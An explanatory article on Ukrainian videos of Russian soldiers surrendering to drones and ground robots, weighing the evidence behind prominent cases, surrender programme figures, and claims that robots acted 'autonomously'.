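# Ukrainian videos of Russian soldiers surrendering to drones and ground robots

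## How a soldier surrenders to a drone, and why Ukraine films it

Since November 2022, nine months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine has published videos of Russian soldiers surrendering to drones. In a typical clip, filmed from the air, a man in a trench or an open field looks up, raises his hands and follows the drone until he reaches Ukrainian soldiers. Since July 2025, some videos have shown ground robots instead. The footage comes from the brigades that operate the drones and robots, the General Staff or the defence ministry, and Ukrainian news sites republish it, often without adding anything. For example, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian soldier surrenders to Edelweiss Mountain Assault Brigade's drone* (2024) consists of a clip released by the 10th Mountain Assault Brigade, which captured the man, and the brigade's caption, which describes him as someone who understands that this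 is not his war.

The aircraft is usually a quadcopter or an FPV ("first-person view") drone. A quadcopter is a small four-rotor drone that can hover, film, drop objects and return for a new battery. The same model can lead a man to safety or bomb him. Before the surrender near Bakhmut in May 2023, a modified DJI Mavic 3 released an explosive over the soldier's trench, according to DroneXL (2023), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its own camera, and it usually carries a charge that explodes on the target, so a soldier who meets one has strong reason to obey but little reason to trust the pilot.

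Ground robots, or unmanned ground vehicles, carry supplies, wounded men, explosives or a gun. Some of their work with prisoners is only transport. In February 2026, an officer of Ukraine's 20th "K-2" drone brigade described how a robot had driven a Russian who had already been captured to the rear near Lyman, according to ArmyInform's *The Prisoner Even Thanks Us* (2026).

Human operators steer all of these machines remotely and decide whether they fire, whereas an autonomous weapon would select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The operator also controls any gestures a drone seems to make. A Ukrainian aerial scout told the Kyiv Post that the pilot of a Mavic can tilt its camera to "nod" for yes or turn it to "shake" for no.

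### The footage of November 2022

On 18 November 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry tweeted a clip, claiming that one of its drones "took into captivity an occupier" and signing off with "Drones know." It gave no date or place for the footage. Business Insider, in an article that 19FortyFive (2022) reposted, could not verify it. Towards the end of the 22-second clip, the man walks up to soldiers, presumably Ukrainian, who are pointing weapons at him. Newsweek's *Ukraine trolls Russia with video of soldier surrendering to drone* noted that some people who replied to the tweet thought he might have been surrendering to those soldiers and not to the drone. The objection is fair, because footage from a drone that films a surrender looks much the same as footage from a drone that guides one.

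The New York Times traced the practice to footage that it says was released in late November 2022. Its December report, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, describes a Russian soldier who throws down his weapon, raises his hands and nervously follows a drone to troops of the 54th Mechanized Brigade. The newspaper says military analysts geolocated the scene to the eastern Donbas region, meaning they matched landmarks in the footage to maps or satellite images. Petro Yatsenko, a spokesman for the Ukrainian headquarters that deals with prisoners of war, told the Times that nobody had planned this surrender. It worked, though much could have gone wrong, and the military decided to try the idea more widely.

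The published descriptions don't settle whether these are one clip or two. The ministry's 22 seconds could be the end of the longer scene, since in both a man with raised hands ends up among Ukrainian soldiers, but nearly every surrender looks like that. The ministry named no brigade or place to compare with the Times account, and 18 November is a little early for "late November". It is safer to count two releases, possibly of the same man, and to apply the Donbas location and Yatsenko's account only to the 54th Brigade footage.

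Soldiers had surrendered to drones before either release. A Ukrainian territorial soldier said in early September 2022 that drones in Kherson had broadcast an order to surrender and that three Russians had complied. The historian James Rogers told Business Insider that Iraqi troops in the first Gulf War signalled surrender to American surveillance drones because they knew a strike would follow. What was new in Ukraine was that soldiers were given instructions for surrendering to a drone.

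### The instructions

The General Staff published its video in Russian in December 2022. Balachuk (2022) set out the steps in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*. The soldier first contacts I Want to Live, a state programme that Ukraine opened that September with a hotline, a website and a Telegram channel. Once the programme's staff have verified him, they give him a starting point and a time. He has to be punctual because a quadcopter can stay in the air only briefly.

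When the soldier sees the drone, he looks straight at it and raises his arms out to the sides and up. The operator replies by moving the drone up and down a few metres, according to coverage of the video quoted in *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022). The drone then leads him at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops. If the battery runs low, the operator flies the drone back to base, and the soldier waits between the two armies until another arrives, then signals to it in the same way. The National Resistance Center, a site of the Ukrainian defence ministry, published a text version of the instructions that adds a guarantee of treatment under the Geneva Convention.

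Soldiers at the meeting point handle the last stage, because a quadcopter can't search a man for a grenade or hold him prisoner.

All of this assumes the surrender was arranged in advance, but many of the published surrenders were not. In those cases operators improvise, dropping notes or using drones fitted with loudspeakers. The 95th Brigade mounted a loudspeaker on a Mavic 3 and broadcast an offer of surrender along the front, according to Ukrainian News' *Ukrainian paratroopers show how they captured occupier using drone*. The 54th Brigade, the unit in the Times story, later released video of a wounded Russian who had sat in a trench for a week after a failed assault. The drone operator dropped him painkillers, water and written instructions, and he crossed to the Ukrainian side under Russian artillery fire. The battalion involved had captured Russians with a drone before, according to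 Censor.NET's *Wounded occupier begged for medicine and water from Ukrainian drone*.

An arranged surrender doesn't have to start with a drone either. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk* recounts that one Russian infantryman in the city wrote to the programme's chatbot, and Ukrainian troops took him and two others prisoner. The soldiers who surrender to drones and those who surrender through the programme are overlapping but different groups, which matters for the figures below.

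### Who the videos are for

The language of each release indicates its intended audience. The General Staff issued its instructions in Russian, for the soldiers who might use them. The ministry wrote its tweet of 18 November in English, for foreigners. Ukrainska Pravda posted the 2024 clip under a slogan in Ukrainian, "If you want to live, follow the bird", which must have reached far more Ukrainians than Russian infantrymen.

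Ukraine uses the videos to encourage Russian soldiers to desert, or at least to doubt. A soldier who knows how to surrender may fight less hard even if he never does it. In December 2022 the Times wrote that it was too early to say whether drones would attract a meaningful number of deserters, but that they might affect morale, which was already low after that autumn's defeats and mobilisation. The videos added to the leaflets, radio appeals and text messages that both armies had used since the invasion. Ukrainian rocket launchers were firing projectiles that held 1,500 leaflets each. In *How Russian Soldiers Can Surrender and Actually Survive*, the programme's spokesman, Matviienko (2025), says that by 2025 such leaflets increasingly explained how to surrender to a drone. He also calls the project a tool of counter-propaganda.

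Russian soldiers hear from their own side that surrender is treason, and many expect to die in Ukrainian hands. A clip of a man reaching the Ukrainian line alive is weak evidence against that fear, because it covers only the first minutes of captivity. Ukraine supplements the clips with filmed interviews and footage from its prisoner-of-war camps, and it lets the Red Cross visit the main camp.

Ukraine's treatment of prisoners was already in the news when the ministry posted its clip on 18 November 2022. That day, other footage circulating on Telegram appeared to show Ukrainian troops killing at least ten Russian captives near the village of Makiivka. Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* reports that Russia announced a search for the perpetrators, and that Mykhailo Podolyak, a Ukrainian official, said some of the Russians had wanted to surrender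 while others opened fire. Two days later, in *Уповноважений про інсценування російськими військовими здачі в полон* (2022), the Ukrainian Ombudsman accused the Russians of feigning surrender, which is itself a war crime, but conceded that investigators had not yet authenticated the video. The shared date is not evidence that the ministry released its clip in response to the footage.

Ukrainian officials say openly that prisoners also have a practical value. After an FPV pilot of the 414th Brigade captured a Russian, the General Staff said that every captive is a chance to free a Ukrainian one, according to Censor.NET's *FPV drone crew commander of 414th Separate Brigade "Magyar Birds" captures occupier*. Ukraine pays its soldiers bonuses for captures. It took 858 more prisoners than Russia did in the first eight months of 2026, according to the Ukrainian headquarters' count reported in 24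 Канал's *В 2026 году Украина ежемесячно берет в плен* (2026).

This purpose conflicts with the promise of survival, because exchanged soldiers can be sent back to the war. By the end of 2025 Russia had got back slightly more than 6,000 soldiers, and at least 237 of them had since died or gone missing at the front, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 10,000 Russian soldiers held captive in Ukraine* (2025). Four of the returned soldiers were in Ukrainian captivity for the second time. By July 2026 there were 20, according to Novinky's *V ukrajinském zajetí je 20 ruských vojáků, kteří se vzdali už podruhé* (2026). Matviienko responds that men who surrender voluntarily may stay in captivity until the fighting ends.

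### What the figures count

The most widely repeated figure in December 2022 was 1.2 million. The Times, citing the military intelligence spokesman Andriy Yusov, reported it as the number of "inquiries" about the programme. Ukrinform's *Ukraine-run advisory platform for safe surrender seen by 1.2M Russians* quotes Yusov more exactly, as saying that 1.2 million people had consulted the project's information resources. Those readers include relatives and people who were just curious. The reported figure for people who had directly asked how to surrender was just over 4,300, or about one for every 280 readers. The Times could not verify either number.

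The 17,000 inquiries that DroneXL reported for June 2023 are approaches to the hotline, as are the 4,300. They fit plausibly with other official totals. Ukrinform's *I Want to Live project for Russians ready to surrender* gives 9,836 applications after six months. The count passed 25,000 after a year, and Ukrinform's *Over 40,000 Russians contact ‘I Want to Live’ project over two years* puts it at 40,157 after two. By mid-2025 it was over 47,000, so growth has slowed a good deal since the first year.

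Few direct requests lead to a surrender. Some callers only want to know how it would work in case they ever need it, according to *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023), a Lieber Institute article by two military lawyers at West Point. After twelve months the programme had brought in 216 soldiers, with another 1,072 waiting to cross, according to Ukrinform's *Over 200 Russian soldiers surrender to Ukraine*. By mid-2025 the total was a little over 400, according to Matviienko, or fewer than one for every hundred applications. The headquarters said in 2024 that it was bringing Russian soldiers across every two days on average, but the two totals imply a rate closer to one man every three or four days from September 2023 to mid-2025.

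Ukraine takes most of its prisoners in other ways. Interfax-Ukraine, citing the project itself, reported that Ukraine had captured more than 10,000 Russians between the invasion and the end of 2025, with 60 to 90 more in an average week. At that rate, ordinary fighting yields as many prisoners in four to seven weeks as the programme did in almost three years. The two totals are easy to confuse. Командиры Провала's *«Хочу жить»*, an article on a Russian-language activist site, describes the drone procedure and then says that thousands have surrendered, but the official total it cites is for all prisoners.

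None of these figures counts surrenders to drones. The closest to an official number is Yatsenko's remark in December 2022 that there had been more than a handful.

### How Russia has responded

Russia has blocked the surrender hotline's phone numbers, and by September 2023 its communications regulator had blocked 256 of the project's web domains. Since 24 September 2022, Russian law has also treated voluntary surrender as a separate crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Командиры Провала. The law took effect six days after the hotline opened and three days after Russia announced its mobilisation, so it may not have been a response to the hotline.

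Matviienko promises that Ukraine will record a soldier who surrenders through its programme as captured in combat, so that his family keeps its state payments and escapes persecution. A published video of him walking behind a drone with his hands up would undo that protection if anyone at home recognised him.

The most serious allegation is that Russian drone pilots kill Russian soldiers who are surrendering. *Russian Drone Operator Eliminates His Own Man for Trying to Give Up* (Litnarovych, 2025) relays a Ukrainian command's account of an explosive dropped on a surrendering soldier near Orikhiv. In January 2026 a Ukrainian battalion released film of four Russians who left a dugout on orders from a drone's loudspeaker. A Russian FPV drone then struck them and two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026). A month later the 24th Brigade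 published similar film from near Chasiv Yar, in which a drone hit one of two men walking with raised hands beneath a reconnaissance drone. ArmyInform's *Occupiers killed their own soldiers who tried to surrender* (2026) reports that the brigade called this the practice of the Russian command.

All three accounts come from the Ukrainian military. Aerial footage can show a man with his hands up and then an explosion, but it can't by itself establish who flew the second drone or what that pilot understood. As propaganda, the clips present Russian commanders as murderers of their own men, but they also show soldiers considering surrender that they may die on the walk. Matviienko cites this danger as a reason to call the hotline first, so that specialists can prepare the crossing. He claims that every evacuation the programme has attempted has succeeded.

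## Surrenders to flying drones: what is confirmed and what rests on a unit's word

The best-documented surrender to a drone is that of Ruslan Anitin, a 30-year-old Russian draftee who had been managing a liquor store. Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade captured him near Bakhmut on 9 May 2023. Stephen Kalin and colleagues told his story in the Wall Street Journal that June, and *The Reason A Russian Soldier Surrendered To A Ukrainian Drone* (Low, 2023) reproduces their article.

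### Ruslan Anitin's surrender

Anitin and two other draftees entered a trench about 200 yards from the Ukrainian positions during the night. The Wagner mercenary who guided them to the front warned them they would be shot if they refused a mission or retreated. For most of the following day, mortars shelled them and quadcopters dropped a few dozen small grenades. At about 7 a.m. a blast wounded Anitin in the head, chest and shoulder. He radioed his commanders for help and got no reply. Both of his companions were badly wounded and killed themselves.

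At around 5 p.m. the soldier stood up without his rifle. He crossed his arms above his head, then drew a finger across his neck and shook his head, to ask the pilots not to kill him. A drone carrying a grenade was already on its way to kill him. Its pilot, a 26-year-old with the call sign Boxer, saw him pleading on the screen and broke off the attack. Colonel Pavlo Fedosenko, who was also watching from a command post a few miles away, radioed the pilots to try to take the man alive.

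The pilots suspected a trap, but they answered him. They moved a drone up and down for yes, and left and right for no. They also flashed its light once for yes and twice for no, a code that Anitin had proposed with his hands. Boxer wrote in Russian on a packet from his rations, telling Anitin to surrender and follow the drone, and filled the packet with dirt so it would drop properly. Anitin climbed over the trench wall to fetch it.

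Two drone units, Achilles and Code 9.2, then took turns leading him through several trenches and along a main road. Each drone flew for about 30 minutes before it needed a new battery. He stopped often to drink, smoke or rest. When he paused beside a disabled armoured vehicle, a shell exploded on its far side, and Russian artillery appeared to be aiming at him. Shrapnel brought down one of the drones. Within sight of the Ukrainian trench, he knelt and took off his helmet and flak jacket to avoid alarming the men inside. Two soldiers pointed rifles at him, pinned him down, tied his hands and loaded him into a Humvee.

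### How good the evidence is

The brigade had published its own version within a day. *Occupier surrenders to Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut* (Romanenko, 2023) relayed a statement by Achilles commander Yurii Fedorenko that already included the note, the escort and shooting from the Russian side. The Journal's reporters then reviewed drone footage, interviewed the pilots and, on 19 May, spoke to Anitin in a detention facility in the Kharkiv region.

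This clip has been checked far more than any other, but all of the checking relied on Ukrainian cooperation. The brigade's own drones filmed the footage, the pilots serve in the brigade, and a guard sat in on the interview. CNN's *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* (McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych) cautions that the video the Journal published was edited and set to music, and that CNN had not seen the raw recording and could not tell whether Anitin had spoken under duress. Fedorenko confirmed the surrender to CNN, but the account came from his own unit. Fox News' *Russian soldier surrenders to drone* and Business Insider's *A Russian draftee says he surrendered to a Ukrainian drone* (2023) retell the Journal's interview and add no evidence.

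An editor can cut an hour, a missed signal or a grenade that fell too close, but the Journal describes its footage as covering Anitin's struggle "in its entirety", which suggests that its reporters saw more than the published clip. Duress could have shaped what Anitin said about his captors, but it can't explain what he does on film. In a second interview in captivity, for Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze*, he praised the Ukrainians for feeding him and treating his wounds. That praise is somewhat less reliable because he depended on them as a prisoner. He also told the Journal that he wanted to go home even if Russia jailed him, which his captors had no obvious reason to coach him to say.

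The accounts differ on what the armed drone did. The Journal reported that Boxer dropped the grenade short of Anitin's position. Fedorenko told Fakty that the drone flew on to complete its mission. Anitin remembered it moving aside and dropping nothing when he came out to test whether his plea had worked. All three accounts could be right if the grenade fell where Anitin couldn't see it.

The accounts differ more importantly on the Russian fire. Fedorenko says that a group of Russians tried to kill Anitin with small arms fire, and that Ukrainian drones and artillery had to suppress them. The Journal describes shells, mortars and bullets, but says only that the artillery "appeared" to be aimed at him. He was crossing ground between two armies in combat, so he would have been under fire whatever anyone thought of his surrender. Outside reporting supports the surrender itself well, but Fedorenko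 is the main source for the claim that Anitin's own side tried to kill him for it.

### Clips that units published themselves

For most other clips, the public has some footage and the unit's caption. The footage can usually show a man gesturing and walking, but the public relies on the caption for his nationality, the date, the place, what happened before the recording and often what happened after it.

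Three of the clips involve FPV drones. In April 2025 the National Guard's Khartiia Brigade released a video in which, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone*, a soldier notices the approaching drone, throws away his weapon and signals that he wants to surrender. The pilot guides him out of a line of trees, then a Mavic takes over watching him. Defensemirror.com (2025), under the same headline, also relied on the brigade's statement. Khartiia called the case unusual because Russians generally respond to Mavics and similar drones. If so, the FPV clips are a poor guide to what normally happens when a soldier meets one.

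The 414th Brigade, known as Magyar's Birds, reported its first capture with an FPV drone on 17 June 2025. A pilot with the call sign Pain was flying the drone at a Russian infantryman when the man raised his hands. Pain escorted him to a neighbouring unit, whose infantry took him prisoner. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* presents all of this in the brigade's words, including its statement that the pilot followed humanitarian law. Outsiders could most easily check the handover, because a second unit received the prisoner, but the article includes no account from that unit.

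A clip credited to the 79th Brigade shows a Russian soldier trying to fend off an FPV drone, even throwing metal debris from a wrecked infantry fighting vehicle at it. The military journalist Andriy Tsaplienko posted the clip on Telegram, and Kyiv Post could not verify it. According to the accompanying report, the drone's persistence forced the soldier to raise his hands and walk towards the Ukrainian positions. His resistance is good evidence that he was not planning to surrender when he met the drone, but it does not show which brigade flew it or where he ended up.

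Several other releases show wounded or exhausted men. In January 2025 Ukraine's Special Operations Forces published film of a drone bringing a bottle of water and a note to a Russian soldier, who put down his weapon and followed it. The Forces said that he had been wounded a month earlier, that his comrades had left him without food or a radio, and that a second man had died beside him. The aerial footage shows none of these earlier events. The text of the note is also unconfirmed; Kyiv Post wrote that it "likely" contained an offer of surrender.

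Most clips don't name the soldier, but in a case from early 2026 the Luhansk Border Department identified a man who had waved a white flag at a drone as Maksat Meredov, a 45-year-old from Turkmenistan who was fighting for Russia. bne IntelliNews' *Turkmen soldier fighting for Russians surrenders to Ukrainian drone* (2026) relays the department's video report, in which a drone crew finds him with a thermal imager and films him trying to eat snow. The troops say they also dropped him water, a note and a hot water bottle. Outside reporters can use his name to try to trace him, but publishing it also exposes him, which is a separate legal problem.

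The 63rd Brigade's loudspeaker drone played a smaller part in a Russian soldier's surrender than the headline of Babaiev's article, *Ukrainian drone with loudspeaker forces Russian soldier to surrender*, suggests. The article opens by stating that the Russian gave up without a single shot. But the soldier it quotes, call sign Dykyi, describes shooting another Russian dead in the same place, then firing and shouting during a search for the survivor. Only after that did the commander send for the loudspeaker. The survivor, who was wounded, came out with his hands up. Ukrainian infantry had already surrounded him, so the drone let them offer surrender without exposing anyone to a man who might still have been armed. The account is Dykyi's, and the photograph above the article is a stock illustration.

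Even clear footage of a man following a drone doesn't prove that he is surrendering, because drones also guide people on their own side. Kyiv Post describes footage from the 95th Brigade in which a drone leads a Ukrainian back to his own lines from the Russian trench where he had been held prisoner. CNN reported that Ukrainian soldiers used a drone to lead a civilian woman to safety after Russians fired on her car.

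Russia publicises such cases too. In June 2026 the state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that a Russian drone had helped a Ukrainian in a hopeless position reach Russian lines and surrender. Three weeks later the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) carried a story in which a Ukrainian drone led a newly mobilised Ukrainian into a house full of Russian troops by mistake. The prisoner told this to a Russian drone commander, who told RIA Novosti, which the newspaper cited. Readers who doubt such an indirect Russian account have reason to be as careful with a Ukrainian brigade's caption.

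### The killing near Orikhiv

Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces posted a video on Telegram on 20 October 2025, alleging that a Russian drone had killed a surrendering Russian soldier near Orikhiv, in the Zaporizhzhia region. They said that the explosive killed him instantly and that the Russian side wanted to hide signs that its soldiers were unwilling to fight. Ukrinform's *Russians drop explosives from drone on their soldier who wanted to surrender* and Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025) both attribute the account to the Southern Defence Forces, and neither includes independent verification.

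The footage alone can't show who flew the drone, so the accusation needs other evidence, such as the type of drone, its flight path or an intercepted order. A second Ukrainian crew that didn't know about the surrender, or a Russian pilot who mistook the man for a Ukrainian, could produce much the same footage.

Other testimony makes the accusation believable but doesn't prove it. Euromaidan Press cites Militarnyi's view that such killings are not isolated. Andrey, a Russian soldier whose account Meduza (2024) published, said that men sent forward under drones couldn't turn back because their own side would kill them. Anitin reported the same threat from his Wagner guide. Both men describe what Russian soldiers expect, and that fear would matter even if the Orikhiv video turned out to show something else. But Andrey was talking about retreat, and neither man saw what happened near Orikhiv.

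Russian media make the same charge against Ukrainian forces. The Rossiyskaya Gazeta article ends by citing an earlier report that fighters from Ukraine's Azov unit were involved in killing a Ukrainian border guard who wanted to surrender, with an explosive dropped from a Ukrainian drone. The article offers no evidence beyond that report, whereas the Ukrainian claim at least came with a video.

### What the units leave out

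Fedorenko told Fakty that he wanted the Anitin video to motivate Russians to lay down their arms. A unit with that aim will publish successful surrenders, but it has little reason to release footage of attempts that fail because the pilot doesn't understand the soldier's signals, the drone's battery runs out, or no infantry are near enough to receive him. The pilots in the Anitin video suspected a trap, and a more nervous crew might have gone through with the attack. Nobody outside the units knows how many attempts fail for every published success, so researchers can't use the clips to estimate the odds of surviving an attempt. They would need the complete recordings from a set of flights, including those that ended in a strike.

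But units on both sides do publish footage of killings, and independent investigators have found the most evidence about these cases. In its 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine examined footage of attacks on soldiers who were visibly too badly injured to fight. The attackers mainly used exploding drones or explosives dropped from drones. Footage from November 2023 shows Russian drones dropping explosives on six heavily wounded Ukrainians. In a video that a Ukrainian unit circulated on 4 December 2024, the operators let a severely wounded Russian with a tourniquet on one leg smoke a cigarette before they kill him. The Commission concluded that both sides had committed war crimes by killing or wounding injured soldiers and by spreading degrading footage of the attacks, often with loud music.

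Ukrainian units have published videos of both rescues and killings of wounded Russians, so a soldier who has seen only the rescues may overestimate his chances.

The Commission's evidence on surrendering soldiers, as opposed to wounded ones, mostly concerns shootings. It examined 32 incidents in which Russian troops killed or wounded 101 Ukrainians who were surrendering or already captured, usually with small arms at close range. Eleven of the 48 Russian deserters it interviewed described direct orders or instructions to take no prisoners, and the Commission inferred that this was a policy. One deserter came close to describing a drone strike. He heard over the radio that an unarmed Ukrainian was waving a white cloth, and then heard a commander order a grenade dropped on him. His testimony establishes that the order was given, but not what happened next. The Commission had also reported cases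 from 2022 in which Ukrainians shot at surrendering or captured Russians, and in 2025 it knew of no later allegations of that kind against Ukraine.

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, counts executions of prisoners and of others who were out of the fight. Its *Report on the Human Rights Situation in Ukraine* (2025) lists 88 such killings by Russian forces and 26 by Ukrainian forces between the invasion and the end of May 2025. Six months later OHCHR put the totals at 96 and 30, with the vast majority of the Ukrainian cases in 2022 and early 2023. By June 2026 the total for Russian forces had reached 129, according to OHCHR's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (2026). The office counts only the cases it can verify, so the true numbers are probably higher. Its totals don't separate drone strikes from shootings, so there is no UN figure for soldiers killed by a drone while trying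 to surrender to one.

In one of the newer Ukrainian cases, OHCHR found that Ukrainian troops executed a severely wounded Russian soldier as they captured him in the Zaporizhzhia region in October 2025, the same region and month as the Orikhiv video. Nothing in the two accounts suggests that they concern the same man.

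## Surrenders to ground robots: what was claimed and what the footage shows

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its ground robots, which it called a first in history. Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, quotes the statement, which begins "Without infantry and without casualties." The brigade said it had used only drones and robots to attack and clear positions in the Kharkiv region and take prisoners. Its own operators give a slightly different account, in which flying drones did at least as much as the robots and infantry took the position at the end.

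### The cardboard sign

The fullest account, Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, draws on the brigade's video and its interview with the crew. An FPV drone struck the Russian position, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines, a little over 20 kilograms of TNT, exploded at the entrance to a dugout. Part of the dugout was still standing, so the crew got an order to hit it again. As a second robot drove up, two Russians put out a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The crew saw it through a flying drone's camera. A major then lowered a Mavic drone and used it to beckon the men, who followed it and lay down where it led them.

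So the robots threatened the two Russians, but a flying drone handled the surrender, much as in the older clips. The robots were built to blow themselves up, so they couldn't lead the men anywhere or guard them. The men lived because the crew noticed the sign in time and held the second robot back.

The claim "without infantry" is true only of the fighting. Infantry were standing by to clear the position after the second strike, and they secured the whole tree line in about 15 minutes once the men had surrendered. One operator said that not a single shot was fired, which is accurate if mines are not counted as shots. The brigade calls the two prisoners survivors, which implies that others died, but it gives no number in its statement. Neighbouring units had already failed twice to storm the position, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners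 in Battlefield First*.

The New York Times returned to the case in May 2026, in a report The Star reprinted as *The killer robots are coming* (2026). Its reporters describe the video in much the same way and interviewed Mykola Zinkevych, the junior lieutenant who commanded the attack. He is a named witness, but also one of the attackers, and the report includes nothing from the prisoners. The brigade didn't give the date of the attack, as *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops* (Fratsyvir, 2025) noted. Zinkevych says the military held the news back for secrecy. The Times places the attack in the summer and the brigade's video file is stamped 8 July, so the delay was probably a few weeks at most.

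In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* gave a very different version, in which the robot fires a rocket and broadcasts "surrender or die", and seventeen Russians come out with their hands up. This seems to be the same operation, because the newspaper also calls it the first of its kind and places it in the Kharkiv region the month before. But the brigade's account has two prisoners, no rocket and no broadcast. Two is the more credible number, because a brigade advertising a historic first is unlikely to have left out fifteen prisoners.

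### Three men beside an armed robot

The second well-known clip matches the headlines more closely. On 27 January 2026 DevDroid, a Ukrainian defence company, released footage of three Russians surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot armed with a machine gun. The men approach it one by one, take off their gear and lie down next to it, according to Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian*. In this account no flying drone leads them away, although Futurism's *Sir Render* notes that a separate drone also appears to be trained on them.

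DevDroid's published statement consists of a few slogans. Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, adds that the 3rd Assault Brigade carried out the operation near Lyman, citing sources of UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian government-backed outlet he writes for. Neither he nor Euromaidan Press explains how the men came to be in front of the robot, whether it had fired at them first, how its operator told them what to do, or how the handover took place. DevDroid wrote that the "exchange fund", the prisoners Ukraine can trade for its own, had grown, so soldiers must have collected the three men at some point. Those soldiers may have been far away or just outside the picture.

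The caption matters because DevDroid had released another film of a Russian prisoner and an armed robot three weeks before. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces had already captured that man, and that fighters of the security service's Alpha unit used a heavier Droid to carry him from the front to their colleagues. A still from either film could look like a surrender to a robot. In the January case near Lyman, the men take off their gear on camera, which supports the claim because prisoners whom soldiers had already searched would have no gear left to take off.

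A film of a capture also advertises DevDroid's robots to other brigades, because Ukrainian soldiers can choose weapons on an internal shopping site, which offered seven models of ground robot when the Times described it. *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*, a Militarnyi article about a different battle, later used the company's photograph of the three prisoners. The article relies on DevDroid's account and quotes its chief executive. None of this suggests that the company staged the surrender, but the public knows about the event mainly from DevDroid, the party with the most to gain from it.

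### The "autonomous" captor

Euromaidan Press wrote that the three Russians had surrendered to "an autonomous combat machine". A Q&A further down the same page describes the robot as operating under remote supervision. Litnarovych credits an "AI robot" with the capture in his headline but calls the Droid a remotely operated vehicle in his text.

The mistake probably comes from the maker's description, which both outlets repeat. DevDroid advertises artificial intelligence for autonomous target detection, acquisition and tracking. "Autonomous" here means that the software finds a person or vehicle in the camera image and tracks it as it moves, not that the robot chooses whom to shoot or decides to take a prisoner. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW*, the operator controls the robot with a tablet or a gamepad. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target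 Detection for UGV Platforms*, DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, says that one mode of the detection software alerts the operator when anything in the scene moves, and another looks specifically for people.

So a person captured the three men near Lyman. He watched them through a camera and could have used a machine gun on them, but didn't. The software may have helped him find them, but nothing in DevDroid's description suggests that it could tell a surrendering man from one who is merely lying down.

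Euromaidan Press made the same mistake about a heavier model, the Droid TW 12.7, when it credited "the autonomous system" with holding a position for a month and a half. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises a Defense One report, describes a remote operator who received targeting data from drones that continuously watched the area.

### Two claims from March 2026

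A fighter with the call sign Mengel, who heads combat training in the 131st Separate Reconnaissance Battalion, described Russians near Huliaipole who heard a machine gun close by and gave up, unaware that the gun was on a robot. The Euromaidan Press headline, *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*, matches his account. But Mengel also said that Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot covered the Russians with their weapons and led them into captivity.

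Only the prisoners could say what they had believed, and the article doesn't quote them. The story is plausible enough, since a machine gun sounds much the same whoever is firing it. Even if it is true, it is a weak example of surrender to a robot, because the Russians gave up under fire, as soldiers always have, and then met human captors. The robot reduced the risk to the Ukrainians, who didn't have to go first.

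Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov made the larger claim on 7 March, when he posted a video and said that more than 100 Russians had laid down their arms that winter thanks to drone units (Petrenko, 2026, *Over 100 Russian troops surrendered to Ukrainian drones last winter*). This figure is much more informative than the "more than a handful" Yatsenko offered in December 2022, and it is believable. At the rate of 60 to 90 prisoners a week the I Want to Live project gave for 2025, Ukraine would have captured roughly 800 to 1,200 Russians over a winter, so the drone units' share would be around a tenth.

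The figure of over 100 surrenders covers flying drones, not ground robots, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* makes clear. In one of its examples, a drone crew spotted signs in the windows of a house asking the Ukrainians to take the men inside prisoner, and relayed instructions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, later attributed the 100 surrenders to "unmanned systems" in an article about ground robots, directly after describing the Lyman case. A reader could easily conclude that ground robots had taken a hundred prisoners. "Thanks to" could also include men whom a drone only found and infantry then captured. Fedorov published no list of cases against which to check the figure.

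### A "first" with no place or date

President Volodymyr Zelensky brought the ground robots to a much bigger audience. In *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), his address for Arms Makers' Day on 13 April, he said that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He didn't say where or when this happened, so some readers thought it was recent.

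The operation Zelensky described was almost certainly the cardboard-sign operation from nine months earlier. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) dates the event in his video to the previous July, and the Times links his claim to the attack that Zinkevych commanded. His phrase "without infantry and without losses on our side" also closely follows the brigade's statement. Counting his claim as a separate case would therefore almost certainly count the same operation twice.

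404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* guessed instead that Zelensky meant an assault by the Khartiia Brigade in "December last year". In April 2026 that would mean December 2025, but Khartiia's spokesman announced the assault a year earlier, on 20 December 2024, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) recorded it the same day. The brigade said the operation took place at the beginning of that month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*.

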